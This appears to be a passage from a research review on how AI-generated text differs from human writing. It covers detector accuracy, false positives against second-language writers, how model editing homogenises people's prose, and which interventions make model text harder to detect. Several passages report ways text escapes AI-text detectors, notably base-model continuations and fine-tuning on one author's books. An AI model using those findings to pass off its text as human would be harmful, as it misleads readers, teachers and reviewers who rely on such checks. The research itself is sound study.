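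Sampling settings made little difference. When a classifier had to tell which of two sampling methods had produced a text from the same model, it was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style* describes a smaller test by the linguist Karolina Rudnicka, who applied Burrows's Delta to short texts about diabetes. A sample of ChatGPT's texts was at a distance of 0.92 from all of ChatGPT's texts and 1.49 from Gemini's. The first distance is slightly too small because the full set of ChatGPT texts included the sample. ChatGPT clearly preferred the word "glucose", while Gemini preferred "sugar".

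### Shared habits and separate ones

Models can differ from one another and still have much in common. In StoryScope's measurements of narrative, two models' centroids were on average 4.3 units apart, and a model's centroid was 6.6 units from the human one. If the five models' centroids are evenly spaced, they share an offset of about 6.0 from the human centroid, and each is 2.7 from the models' average. The typical human story was 33 units from the human centroid, so the shared offset is small compared with the differences between individual stories. The offset is still enough to identify most stories as human or model-written, because it is spread over hundreds of features.

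The style that models share changes over time. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on each of their 23 model versions and tested it on all the others. The GPT-4o detector identified 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, which was released around the same time. The GPT-4 detector identified only 0.2% of those by GPT-5.4, which comes from the same company. Detectors trained on the GPT-5.6 models did equally badly on GPT-4. Detection carried over less well between versions whose vocabularies differed more, with a correlation of −0.85.

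A new model can avoid detection by a detector trained on older models without writing more like a person. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector only on Meta's earlier models, it caught 3.8% of the abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from 2026. When they trained it on Muse-Glimmer's own rewrites, it caught 97.4%. Muse-Glimmer's abstracts were almost as easy to tell from human ones as the older models' were, but they differed in other ways.

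Commercial detectors also have difficulty with new models. When Pangram released version 3.3, it acknowledged that the previous version had been labelling some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. Combining detectors to cover every model causes more human text to be flagged. Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 detectors that each flagged 1% of human abstracts, and the combination flagged 11.9%.

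### Base-model text

Detectors miss most text by base models. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) reports this for leading commercial detectors. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) finds that Pangram 4 flags few plain continuations by base models, and fewer still when the models are larger.

This agrees with the gap that Anand and colleagues found between base models and assistants, though the detectors' training may again explain part of it. Sun and colleagues avoided that problem by training a separate classifier for each kind of model. One told four base models apart 87.3% of the time, and the other told the assistants built from them apart 96.3% of the time. Base models therefore have recognisable habits too, though weaker ones. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the base models continued web text and the assistants answered questions.

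### Who gets wrongly flagged

Early detectors often mistook the work of second-language writers for AI text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an experiment with seven detectors from 2023. They wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged were especially predictable, so the writers' limited vocabulary probably contributed to the errors.

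*Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that such groups also differ in topic and writing habits, so the gap may not be due to language ability alone. In a more direct test, ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the eighth-graders' essays, and detectors then flagged many more of them. But a model had edited those essays, so the flags weren't entirely wrong.

Newer detectors use different methods, so the results from 2023 may not apply to them. Whitcomb reports a commentator's test in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the Pan African Review had published before 2024. Those were finished articles by experienced writers, so the test provides little evidence about language learners. There is even less evidence about other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes only anecdotal reports that detectors and people mistake autistic writers'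 prose for AI writing.

Formulaic genres caused similar errors. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reviews 2023 research in which literature reviews were especially prone to false positives and software flagged more than 8% of human manuscripts in some types of medical journal. Pangram's single error on 5,000 scientific abstracts suggests that detectors can overcome this problem. In Epoch AI's test, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, which doesn't fit the pattern.

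As theory predicts, short texts remain difficult because they contain less evidence. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts of under 300 words. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer (2026), whom a reader had accused of using AI, reports that Pangram labelled a section of about 300 words as entirely AI-written with high confidence, but labelled the whole 5,000-word essay as entirely human. He says he wrote all of it himself. When he split the section into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled those human too. One case can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a confident verdict can depend on how the text is divided.

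### How many flags are wrong?

A false positive rate doesn't directly give the chance that a particular flag is wrong. That also depends on how much of the text comes from models. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 5% are model-written, with a detector that catches 90% of model text and wrongly flags 1% of human text:

- It flags 450 of the 500 model-written essays.
- It also flags 95 of the 9,500 human essays.
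- Of the 545 flags, 95 are wrong, which is about 17%.

If half the essays were model-written, the same detector would flag 4,500 essays correctly and 50 wrongly, so about 1% of its flags would be wrong. If 5% were model-written and the false positive rate were 0.02%, as Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, about two of 452 flags would be wrong. Madler's structural classifier catches over 99% of AI posts but wrongly flags about 7% of human ones, so with the same 5% share of model text, 57% of its flags would be wrong.

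According to Nakajima and Mizuno, the AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to screen one of its tracks in 2026 and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of that track's total, without review.

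## How model use changes human writing

Many people now ask a model to edit their drafts, and comparing each draft with the edited version provides another test of the averaging claim. If models pull writing towards the human average, long sentences should get shorter and short ones longer. If they pull it towards a style of their own, most texts should change in the same direction.

Suppose people's stories average 18 words per sentence, with a standard deviation of 5, and a model moves every story a fifth of the way to some target. The standard deviation falls to 4 whatever the target is. The mean stays at 18 if the target is 18 words, but rises to 20 if the target is 28. Reduced variation therefore fits both explanations, and only a change in the mean can distinguish them.

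### Edited texts move in one direction

*Voice Under Revision* compares 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories, with versions revised by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When asked to improve the stories while preserving their meaning, all three models changed 13 stylistic features in the same direction. On average, commas became 67% more frequent and contractions 31% less frequent. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Asking the models just to rewrite the stories had much the same effect, and asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller.

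The stories also became more alike. Claude's versions varied less than the originals on 45 of 58 features. A program that matched each new version to the original closest in style picked the correct original 14% of the time for GPT-5.4 but less than 2% of the time for Claude and Gemini.

These models clearly don't move personal stories towards the average personal story, but they might be moving them towards the average of all writing, because much published prose is more formal than a Reddit confession. That shift would also remove contractions and the word "I".

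In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied more formal texts, 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Each student had revised a first draft after getting expert feedback. The researchers gave three models the same drafts and feedback, then compared the models' revisions with the students'. The students typically changed the rate of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models used 57% to 90% more adjectives than the drafts and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used at least 40% more adjectives.

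On a map of the essays' meanings, the models' revisions moved in a common direction, into a region that no human essay occupied. This doesn't show that the models' style lies outside the human range, because the map represents meaning, covers one topic and reduces the essays to two dimensions. If the same pattern held for style in general, it would be strong evidence against the idea that models write like the average of their training data.

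### Less variation and weaker clues to the author

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026) is the largest study of this kind, covering more than 880,000 texts in seven datasets. In one experiment, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT was released. The researchers gave each text a complexity score that averages five measures, such as the share of distinct words and the distance between grammatically linked words.

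They report that rewriting reduced the variance of this score by 21% to 50%. If every text moved the same fraction of the way to a target, as in the sentence-length example, that fraction would be between 11% and 29%. Variance fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and dataset in the main comparison, but rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts. Some of the measures depend on length, so part of the fall could come from the rewrites being more similar in length.

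Sourati and colleagues tested in which direction the texts changed, using writing by people whose traits were known, including student essays, Facebook posts and speeches in the US Congress. They trained classifiers to predict each trait from the original texts, then applied the same classifiers to rewritten versions. F1 scores fell by about six points on average. The score for age fell the most, from 0.35 to 0.26, when guessing would score 0.24.

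When the classifiers were wrong about rewritten texts, they more often predicted that the writer was older, male or a Democrat, or had stronger moral concerns or less empathy. The congressional speeches came from a sample balanced by age group, sex and party, so the errors should have gone both ways about equally if the models had pulled the speeches towards the middle of the sample. The lopsided errors suggest that the models pull text towards a style of their own. The labels are narrower than they sound, since "older" here means only that a text resembled speeches by older members of Congress. Word counts describe the change more directly. Rewritten texts had fewer pronouns, swear words and conversational words such as "yeah", and more words for positive emotions.

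A classifier trained only on original texts might miss clues that rewriting alters but doesn't remove, so the researchers also measured links between traits and particular words before and after rewriting. The gap between men's and women's use of negative-emotion words shrank from 0.25 standard deviations to 0.09, but the correlation between those words and neuroticism barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.20. The study counts some links as lost even though they hardly changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which was enough to make it statistically insignificant.

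### Experiments with people

Those tests used unedited model output, but people can reject a model's suggestions or edit its drafts. Trott's *Language models and language change* describes a 2024 study in which people wrote argumentative essays without help, with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, or with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those in either other group. If training a model to imitate an enormous text collection were enough to pull writers towards the average, GPT-3 should have had a similar effect. The result fits the evidence that post-training causes much of the narrowing.

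In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to write texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. Each person wrote some texts alone and produced others by editing a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini. As measured by a style embedding, editing moved the drafts towards the person's own style more than towards other people's. Editing also lowered the drafts' scores from Pangram's AI-text detector.

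Even so, the edited texts were still closer to the model's style than to the same person's unassisted writing. They also resembled each other more than the unassisted texts did. The participants didn't seem to notice, and considered the edited texts just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o mini. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among those without access. But the researchers randomly assigned only access to the model. The 27 heavy users chose to rely on it, and people without a strong opinion may be more willing to let a model write for them. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem.

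*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI and found that AI use made their work slightly more alike. A conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of 0.334 standard deviations and finds that publication bias doesn't explain it. If similarity scores follow bell curves, a random score from the AI-assisted work would be higher than one from the unassisted work about 59% of the time.

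De Rooij and Biskjaer define homogenisation as a loss of variety in meaning, so their result is about ideas rather than style. Their analysis combines laboratory experiments with real-world comparisons without random assignment, but PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports that the effect appeared in both.

### Trends since ChatGPT's release

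Experiments can show that using a model changes what people write in a particular task. To find out whether writing has changed more widely, researchers have to compare texts from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and many other things changed over that period too.

Sourati and colleagues tracked the monthly variance of their complexity score in 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts, starting in 2018. Their model allowed for an existing trend, a sudden change at ChatGPT's release and a different slope afterwards. After the release, the variance began to fall, or fell faster, in all three collections. It was already falling in the abstracts before then, and only the news articles showed a sudden drop. Average complexity rose over the same period, which a pull towards the old average wouldn't cause.

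The researchers then tested whether the share of AI text in earlier months, as estimated by Binoculars, helped predict later variance. It did for abstracts and Reddit stories but not for news. The Reddit result is fragile because they estimated 40 effects of earlier months from only 62 months of usable data. Binoculars misses most abstracts that recent assistants have rewritten, so its estimates of AI use are rough.

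Changes in vocabulary are much easier to see. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, examined 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how many abstracts would contain it in 2024. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted. By their definition, 454 words were unusually frequent in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021. The 2021 words were nearly all about the pandemic, such as "coronavirus", whereas the 2024 words were nearly all matters of style.

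These figures are evidence against the averaging claim, because a pull towards the old average wouldn't make hundreds of style words more common within two years.

Kobak and colleagues also used the words to estimate how many authors use models. In 2024, the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, so if models caused the whole increase, they must have processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. Two larger sets of words gave minimums of 13.4% and 13.6%. Estimates for different groups of papers ranged from about 5% for Britain and Australia to 41% for computational papers from China, but the difference may arise because native speakers are better at deleting the words that models overuse.

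The estimates assume that people haven't started using these words themselves. Kobak and colleagues can't separate that effect from model use, though they expect people's own habits to change much more slowly. Trott similarly distinguishes reading more model text from changing one's own sense of which words are normal, and only the second is a change in how people write without a model.

Juzek (2026) looked for the same trend in news in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*. Juzek had GPT-4.1 mini complete up to 100,000 half-sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, then compared its words with those in the real second halves. In English, 5,180 of the model's completions used "emphasize" near the start, compared with 16 of the human ones. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. The model's text was always compared with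 human text in the same language, so averaging each language separately can't explain the shared preference. Juzek suggests that models may learn it mostly from English and carry it over to other languages.

The 20 words that the model overused most in each language became more common in 26 languages between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. Their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while that of words the model used at human rates fell by 4.5%. The overused words rose by 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German but fell by 29.9% in Japanese.

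Part of the rise could be an artefact of how Juzek chose the words. The words were selected partly because they were rare in news from 2020 and 2021, and words that are unusually rare in one period tend to become more common in the next. But the average rise was still 11.5% when Juzek required at least ten uses in the human sample. In ten languages with data back to 2012, similarly selected words were fairly stable until 2022 and then rose. The mix of news sites in the collection also changed over time, and Juzek could not correct for this.

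### When the human baseline moves

Detectors depend on differences between model and human writing, which can shrink as people who use models pick up their habits. In the earlier example of a model with an offset of 0.3 on each of 100 features, the AUROC was about 0.98. If human writing moved a third of the way toward the model's on every feature, the offset would fall to 0.2 and the AUROC to 0.92. A threshold that used to flag 1% of human texts would then flag about 9% of the texts people wrote entirely themselves.

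A different problem arises when model text gets into a collection that researchers believe is human-written. Suppose model text makes up a tenth of the collection, and a developer sets a detector's threshold to flag only 1% of the texts. The detector can then catch at most a tenth of the model text, because catching more would exceed the 1% limit. A detector that caught all the model text would appear to have a false positive rate of at least 10%, and the developer might try to fix it even though it was working well.

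TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* describes Fırat Mıhcı's analysis of 18,989 abstracts. Mıhcı warns of both problems, though he has a commercial interest in the subject as the founder of HumanizeMy.ai. In computational linguistics, words associated with AI rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 after late 2022. In mathematics they rose only from 0.9 to 1.3, a difference that chance could explain. The baseline is moving faster in some fields than in others, so a threshold that suits mathematicians could be unfair to linguists.

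Individual words can also go out of fashion. "Delve" appeared in 2.75% of Mıhcı's abstracts from 2024 but only 0.12% of those from 2026, for which the data are incomplete. Newer models may use it less, or authors may have learned to delete it. The gap between human and model writing may not close steadily, because new models write in new ways that people haven't yet picked up.

Researchers can avoid contamination by using only texts from before ChatGPT, as Nieth and colleagues did, but those texts become a little less representative of current writing every year. Collecting new human writing is also difficult because paid participants may use models, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected happened in their pilot.

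## What happens when the narrowing is reduced

To learn which difference from human text makes a model's text recognisable, researchers can change how the model writes and test whether detection gets harder. Comparing the two kinds of text can only show that they differ. If low spread makes the model's text detectable, more varied text should be harder to detect. If the cause is instead the offset between the model's average and the human one, extra variety should make little difference, but moving the model's average towards the human one should make detection harder.

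A model can have both an offset and low spread, and in the earlier example with 100 independent features, either one was enough for detection on its own. So if detection stays easy after spread rises, the offset must be enough, but the low spread could have been enough too.

### Sampling and prompts

Raising the temperature often produces errors before it produces enough variety, and excluding tokens ranked below a cutoff doesn't solve the problem in open-ended writing. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that the losses from cutoffs multiply over a text. At each step where valid and invalid tokens are mixed in the ranking, a cutoff strict enough to exclude the invalid ones also excludes some valid ones. If it keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each of 50 such steps, only about 0.5% of valid texts remain possible. Larger models did only slightly better in the researchers' tests.

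Adjusting the temperature doesn't seem to reduce the offset either, since it hardly changed most models' average style in the benchmark where they continued human texts.

Changing the prompt can have a much larger effect than changing the temperature. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compares two ways of asking for travel destinations. When the prompt asked for one destination, the answers were concentrated on very few places at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0. When it asked for a list with probabilities, a single response covered 34 or 35 destinations. The listed probabilities had an entropy of about 4 bits, equivalent to 16 to 19 equally likely choices.

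Zhang and colleagues call this kind of prompt verbalized sampling. A model that nearly always tells the same joke about coffee can still write a varied list, because the most likely list of five jokes contains five different jokes. In *Verbalized Sampling*, they collected 30 texts per prompt from a range of assistants and measured diversity as one minus the mean similarity between the texts' embeddings, as a percentage.

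| What the prompt asked for | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five texts | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five texts with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling produced texts 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those produced by asking for one at a time. In a separate comparison with a base model, it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Larger models gained more than smaller ones.

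Most of the improvement came from asking for five texts at once in a plain list, which accounts for 59% of the gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. Human raters saw a similar pattern for jokes, but not for stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they gave 2.74 to pairs of stories written one at a time, 2.76 to pairs from plain lists and 3.06 to pairs from lists with probabilities.

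*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that asking for probabilities could even be a disadvantage. Its measure, diversity coverage, is the total quality score of all the distinct answers divided by the highest total possible. For open-ended questions with 200 answers each, GPT-4o covered 24.8% when the prompt asked for every answer it could think of, and 19.6% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. With wording closer to the original verbalized sampling prompt, it covered 17.5% with probabilities and 16.9% without. Asking for many answers therefore works about as well without probabilities as with them.

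Asking for a long list of answers increases variety but can lower quality. In another test by Liu and colleagues, a randomly chosen model gave 13.7 distinct answers out of 50 when asked for one at a time, and 27.8 when asked to list as many as it could. The average quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10, and later answers in a list were generally worse. On another set of questions, the listed answers were about a third as long as those given one at a time. A reward model scored the quality, so part of the fall may reflect its preference for typical answers.

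These studies measured variety and quality, not detection. Shorter answers would also complicate a detection test, because they give a detector less evidence.

An offset can remain when spread rises, as one experiment in *Verbalized Sampling* shows. Models played people being asked by a fundraiser to donate to a children's charity. The verbalized sampling prompt brought the variety of their replies close to that of the human participants. But the language was still less simple, with a higher reading grade than the human replies and those of a small Llama model fine-tuned on real replies.

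### Changing the training

GX-Chen and colleagues traced mode collapse to the distribution that reinforcement learning aims for, so they changed that distribution. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), chooses one good answer that the reference model considers likely, called the anchor. It then gives every other good answer y a new reward:

new reward of y = R(anchor) + β × log(π_ref(anchor) ÷ π_ref(y))

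MARA gives a good answer more reward the rarer it is under the reference model, by exactly enough to cancel its rarity. In the earlier example, four equally good answers have reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the first answer as the anchor and a β of 0.1, the rarest gets a bonus of 0.14. At the optimum, all four answers have a probability of 25%. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

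However, people don't give every good answer equally often. In the same example, making the good answers equally likely raises the mean sentence length from the reference model's 16.6 words to 19.5. If the reference model had matched human writing, MARA would have prevented collapse but moved the mean 2.9 words away from the human one. The method therefore makes more sense for finding many different solutions than for writing as people do.

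*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* tries to keep the variety of a base model's content while changing how the model expresses it. In pretraining, each document comes after labels for things such as its topic and main events. In post-training, the model learns to write an answer that fits its labels, but it is not trained on which labels to choose. Given a prompt, the finished model first writes labels, with much of the variety it learned in pretraining, and then writes an answer that fits them.

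In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between an ordinary fine-tuned model and its base model. Adding more examples reduced variety under ordinary fine-tuning but increased it under the new method. The method can't repair an existing assistant because the labels have to be present from pretraining onwards.

The study measures variety in the content of these stories, such as location, genre and the main character's name. The wording still comes from post-training, by design. If detectors mostly rely on wording, they should recognise these stories as easily as an ordinary assistant's. The study's benchmarks don't test that prediction.

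Fine-tuning on human answers can change spread and offset together, because it trains the model to match the whole distribution of those answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures diversity by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. It divides the model's chance of a match by the human chance, so a ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as people do.

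Before fine-tuning, three of four small assistants had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on questions from three large social surveys. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four had ratios close to 1 on every survey. On programming problems, where the study compared the structure of solutions, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1. Fine-tuning can therefore correct low variety in language models, at least for survey answers and code.

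The study also proves a limit on how wrong a model's diversity can be:

difference between the two chances of a match ≤ √KL(p‖q)

where p is the human distribution and q is the model's. Suppose two people give the same answer 20% of the time, which corresponds to five effective answers. If the KL divergence is 0.01, the model's answers must match between 10% and 30% of the time, so it has between 3.3 and 10 effective answers. That is a loose guarantee even for a short answer, and it disappears for an essay. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, and the square root of 5 is more than 1, which allows any chance of a match at all.

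If fine-tuning brought the KL divergence to zero, no detector could work, because the two distributions would be identical. But we couldn't tell from this whether the difference in spread or the difference in offset had made the text detectable, since both would disappear at once.

### Asking for a particular author's style

Imitation is a better test because it gives the model a specific style to copy. Researchers chose 100 Amazon reviewers who wrote very consistently for *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*. They showed six models three reviews by one person at a time and asked for a new review in the same style about another kind of product. The models wrote 2,400 reviews in total.

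In a style embedding, two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations were 0.300 from the reviews they imitated, and Claude Opus's were 0.377. The other four models' imitations were more than 0.43 away, so a review by a randomly chosen stranger would usually have been closer to the target author's style.

Gemini did best partly by copying. With each of two prompts, about 700 sentences in its reviews matched the examples word for word. Two sets of real reviews by the same people had 58 such matches. The prompt that forbade copying made little difference to Gemini. The other models copied less than people repeat themselves, which suggests that these models missed the reviewers' favourite phrases.

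If models pulled every review towards the human average, the most distinctive reviewers should have been the hardest to imitate. The correlations between a reviewer's distinctiveness and the imitations' distance from that reviewer's writing were all weak (−0.16 to 0.15), and none was statistically significant. This is only mild evidence against a pull towards the average, because the researchers measured distinctiveness by how far each reviewer was from the nearest other reviewers, not from the average of all of them.

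On a two-dimensional map, the reviews from Gemini, Claude Opus and two versions of GPT-5.2 spread about as widely as the human ones, while those from DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast clustered more tightly. A classifier still picked the correct source out of seven (the six models and people) about 87% of the time, and it recognised more than 95% of the human reviews. The GPT-5.2 reviews were therefore varied but still mostly separate from the human ones, as we would expect if the offset is enough for detection.

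The evidence on spread is weak because such maps distort spread, and because imitating 100 people should produce varied text anyway. The classifier's accuracy may come partly from typography rather than style. Its list of the most useful words includes "I've", "it's" and "don't" twice each, probably because it treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters.

Newer models can imitate people more closely. *Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, 2026) compared model drafts with people's own writing on 324 tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 closed 71% to 75% of the gap in style between an ordinary draft and the author's own work, while drafts that people had edited themselves closed 24%. A classifier could still separate the imitations from human text, with an AUROC between 0.93 and 1.00.

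Those two results are compatible because an overall similarity score gives some weight to every aspect of style, while a classifier can rely on the few where a model consistently differs from people. Length was one of these, and Maier and colleagues conclude that it explains most of the success in detecting GPT-5.5, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 has a real stylistic signature. Because their classifier adds up weighted features, it mainly detects offset.

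### Fine-tuning on one author's books

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) found the largest change in detection, in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and details of the passage's content.

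The researchers then fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of one living author. They divided the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained each copy to write the excerpts from their descriptions. They left the original passages that the writers and models had to emulate out of the training data.

| Source of the passages | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
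|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted assistants | 97% | 91% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on one author | 3% | 0% |

The last row is based on one passage from each of the 30 models, so 3% is one passage. The true rate for Pangram could be as high as about 17%, which is still far below 97%. The fine-tuned models' passages shared little wording with the original books, so the models weren't simply reproducing them.

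Fine-tuning also changed which passages readers preferred. Readers with training in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages to those from prompted assistants, for both quality and faithfulness to the author's style. After fine-tuning, the estimated chance that they would choose the model's passage was 58% for quality and 74% for style. For general readers, the estimates were 70% and 80%.

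Before fine-tuning, the trained readers tended to prefer passages with lower detection scores. Clichés explained about 16% of that relationship, so the detection scores and the readers' preferences partly reflected the same habits. After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost none of it.

A model fine-tuned on one novelist should still write with less variety than people in general. If Pangram flagged text only because it was narrow, these models should have remained easy to detect. The result fits better with Pangram recognising the particular habits of assistants, which the fine-tuning largely replaced with an author's.

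Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't measure spread, and one passage per model wouldn't have been enough to do so reliably. The prompted passages also came from three assistants and covered 20 additional authors, so fine-tuning wasn't the only difference between the two groups. The low detection rate may also be temporary. Pangram's training data probably included output from few models of this kind, and a classifier trained on their output might find habits specific to them. Sun and colleagues could almost always tell two copies of one base model apart after fine-tuning them on different assistants' answers.

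The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that training a model to predict text inevitably makes it write in a recognisable average style. Fine-tuning on books uses the same objective as pretraining, yet it removed most of what Pangram detected.

### What changed when detection fell

Anand and colleagues intervened more directly by locating part of the shift that post-training causes in a model's internal activity and reducing it. Detectors then flagged the model's text less often, while the text stayed about as relevant and coherent. This is strong evidence that post-training causes much of what detectors detect. It is weaker evidence about offset and spread, because the same change could have affected both.

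They also measured how closely each model's text matched word sequences in a large collection of mostly human writing. Given the same openings, post-trained models matched it less closely than base models did. A model that returned to the average of its training data should have matched it more closely. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* concludes that current detectors respond more to traces of instruction tuning and to local context than to any constant feature of machine writing.

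The table sets out what each kind of change did to spread, offset and detection.

| Change | Spread | Offset | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for several answers | Rose | Remained in reading grade | Not measured |
| MARA | Rose | Not measured | Not measured |
| Annotated training data | Rose in content | Not measured | Not measured |
| Fine-tuning on many people's answers | Moved towards the human level | Not measured separately | Not measured |
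| Prompting for one reviewer's style | Close to human for four of six models | Remained for most models | Stayed easy |
| Fine-tuning on one author's books | Not measured | Fell, judging by readers | Fell from 97% to 3% |
| Reducing the internal effect of post-training | Not measured | Probably fell | Fell |

The studies that deliberately raised spread didn't run detectors, and the two changes that made detection harder targeted the model's style rather than its spread. This evidence favours offset as the main reason current detectors work, but low spread could also contribute, especially when a detector can examine many texts from the same source.

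A direct test would compare stories that a model wrote one at a time with stories it wrote in lists, matched for length and quality. Researchers would need to check that writing in lists had made the style more varied, as well as the content, without changing the average style. They would also have to train a new detector on each set, because an existing one might miss the listed stories only because they differed from its training data. Low spread would be part of the cause of detection if the detector for the more varied stories did clearly worse, but it would not be necessary for detection if both detectors did equally well.
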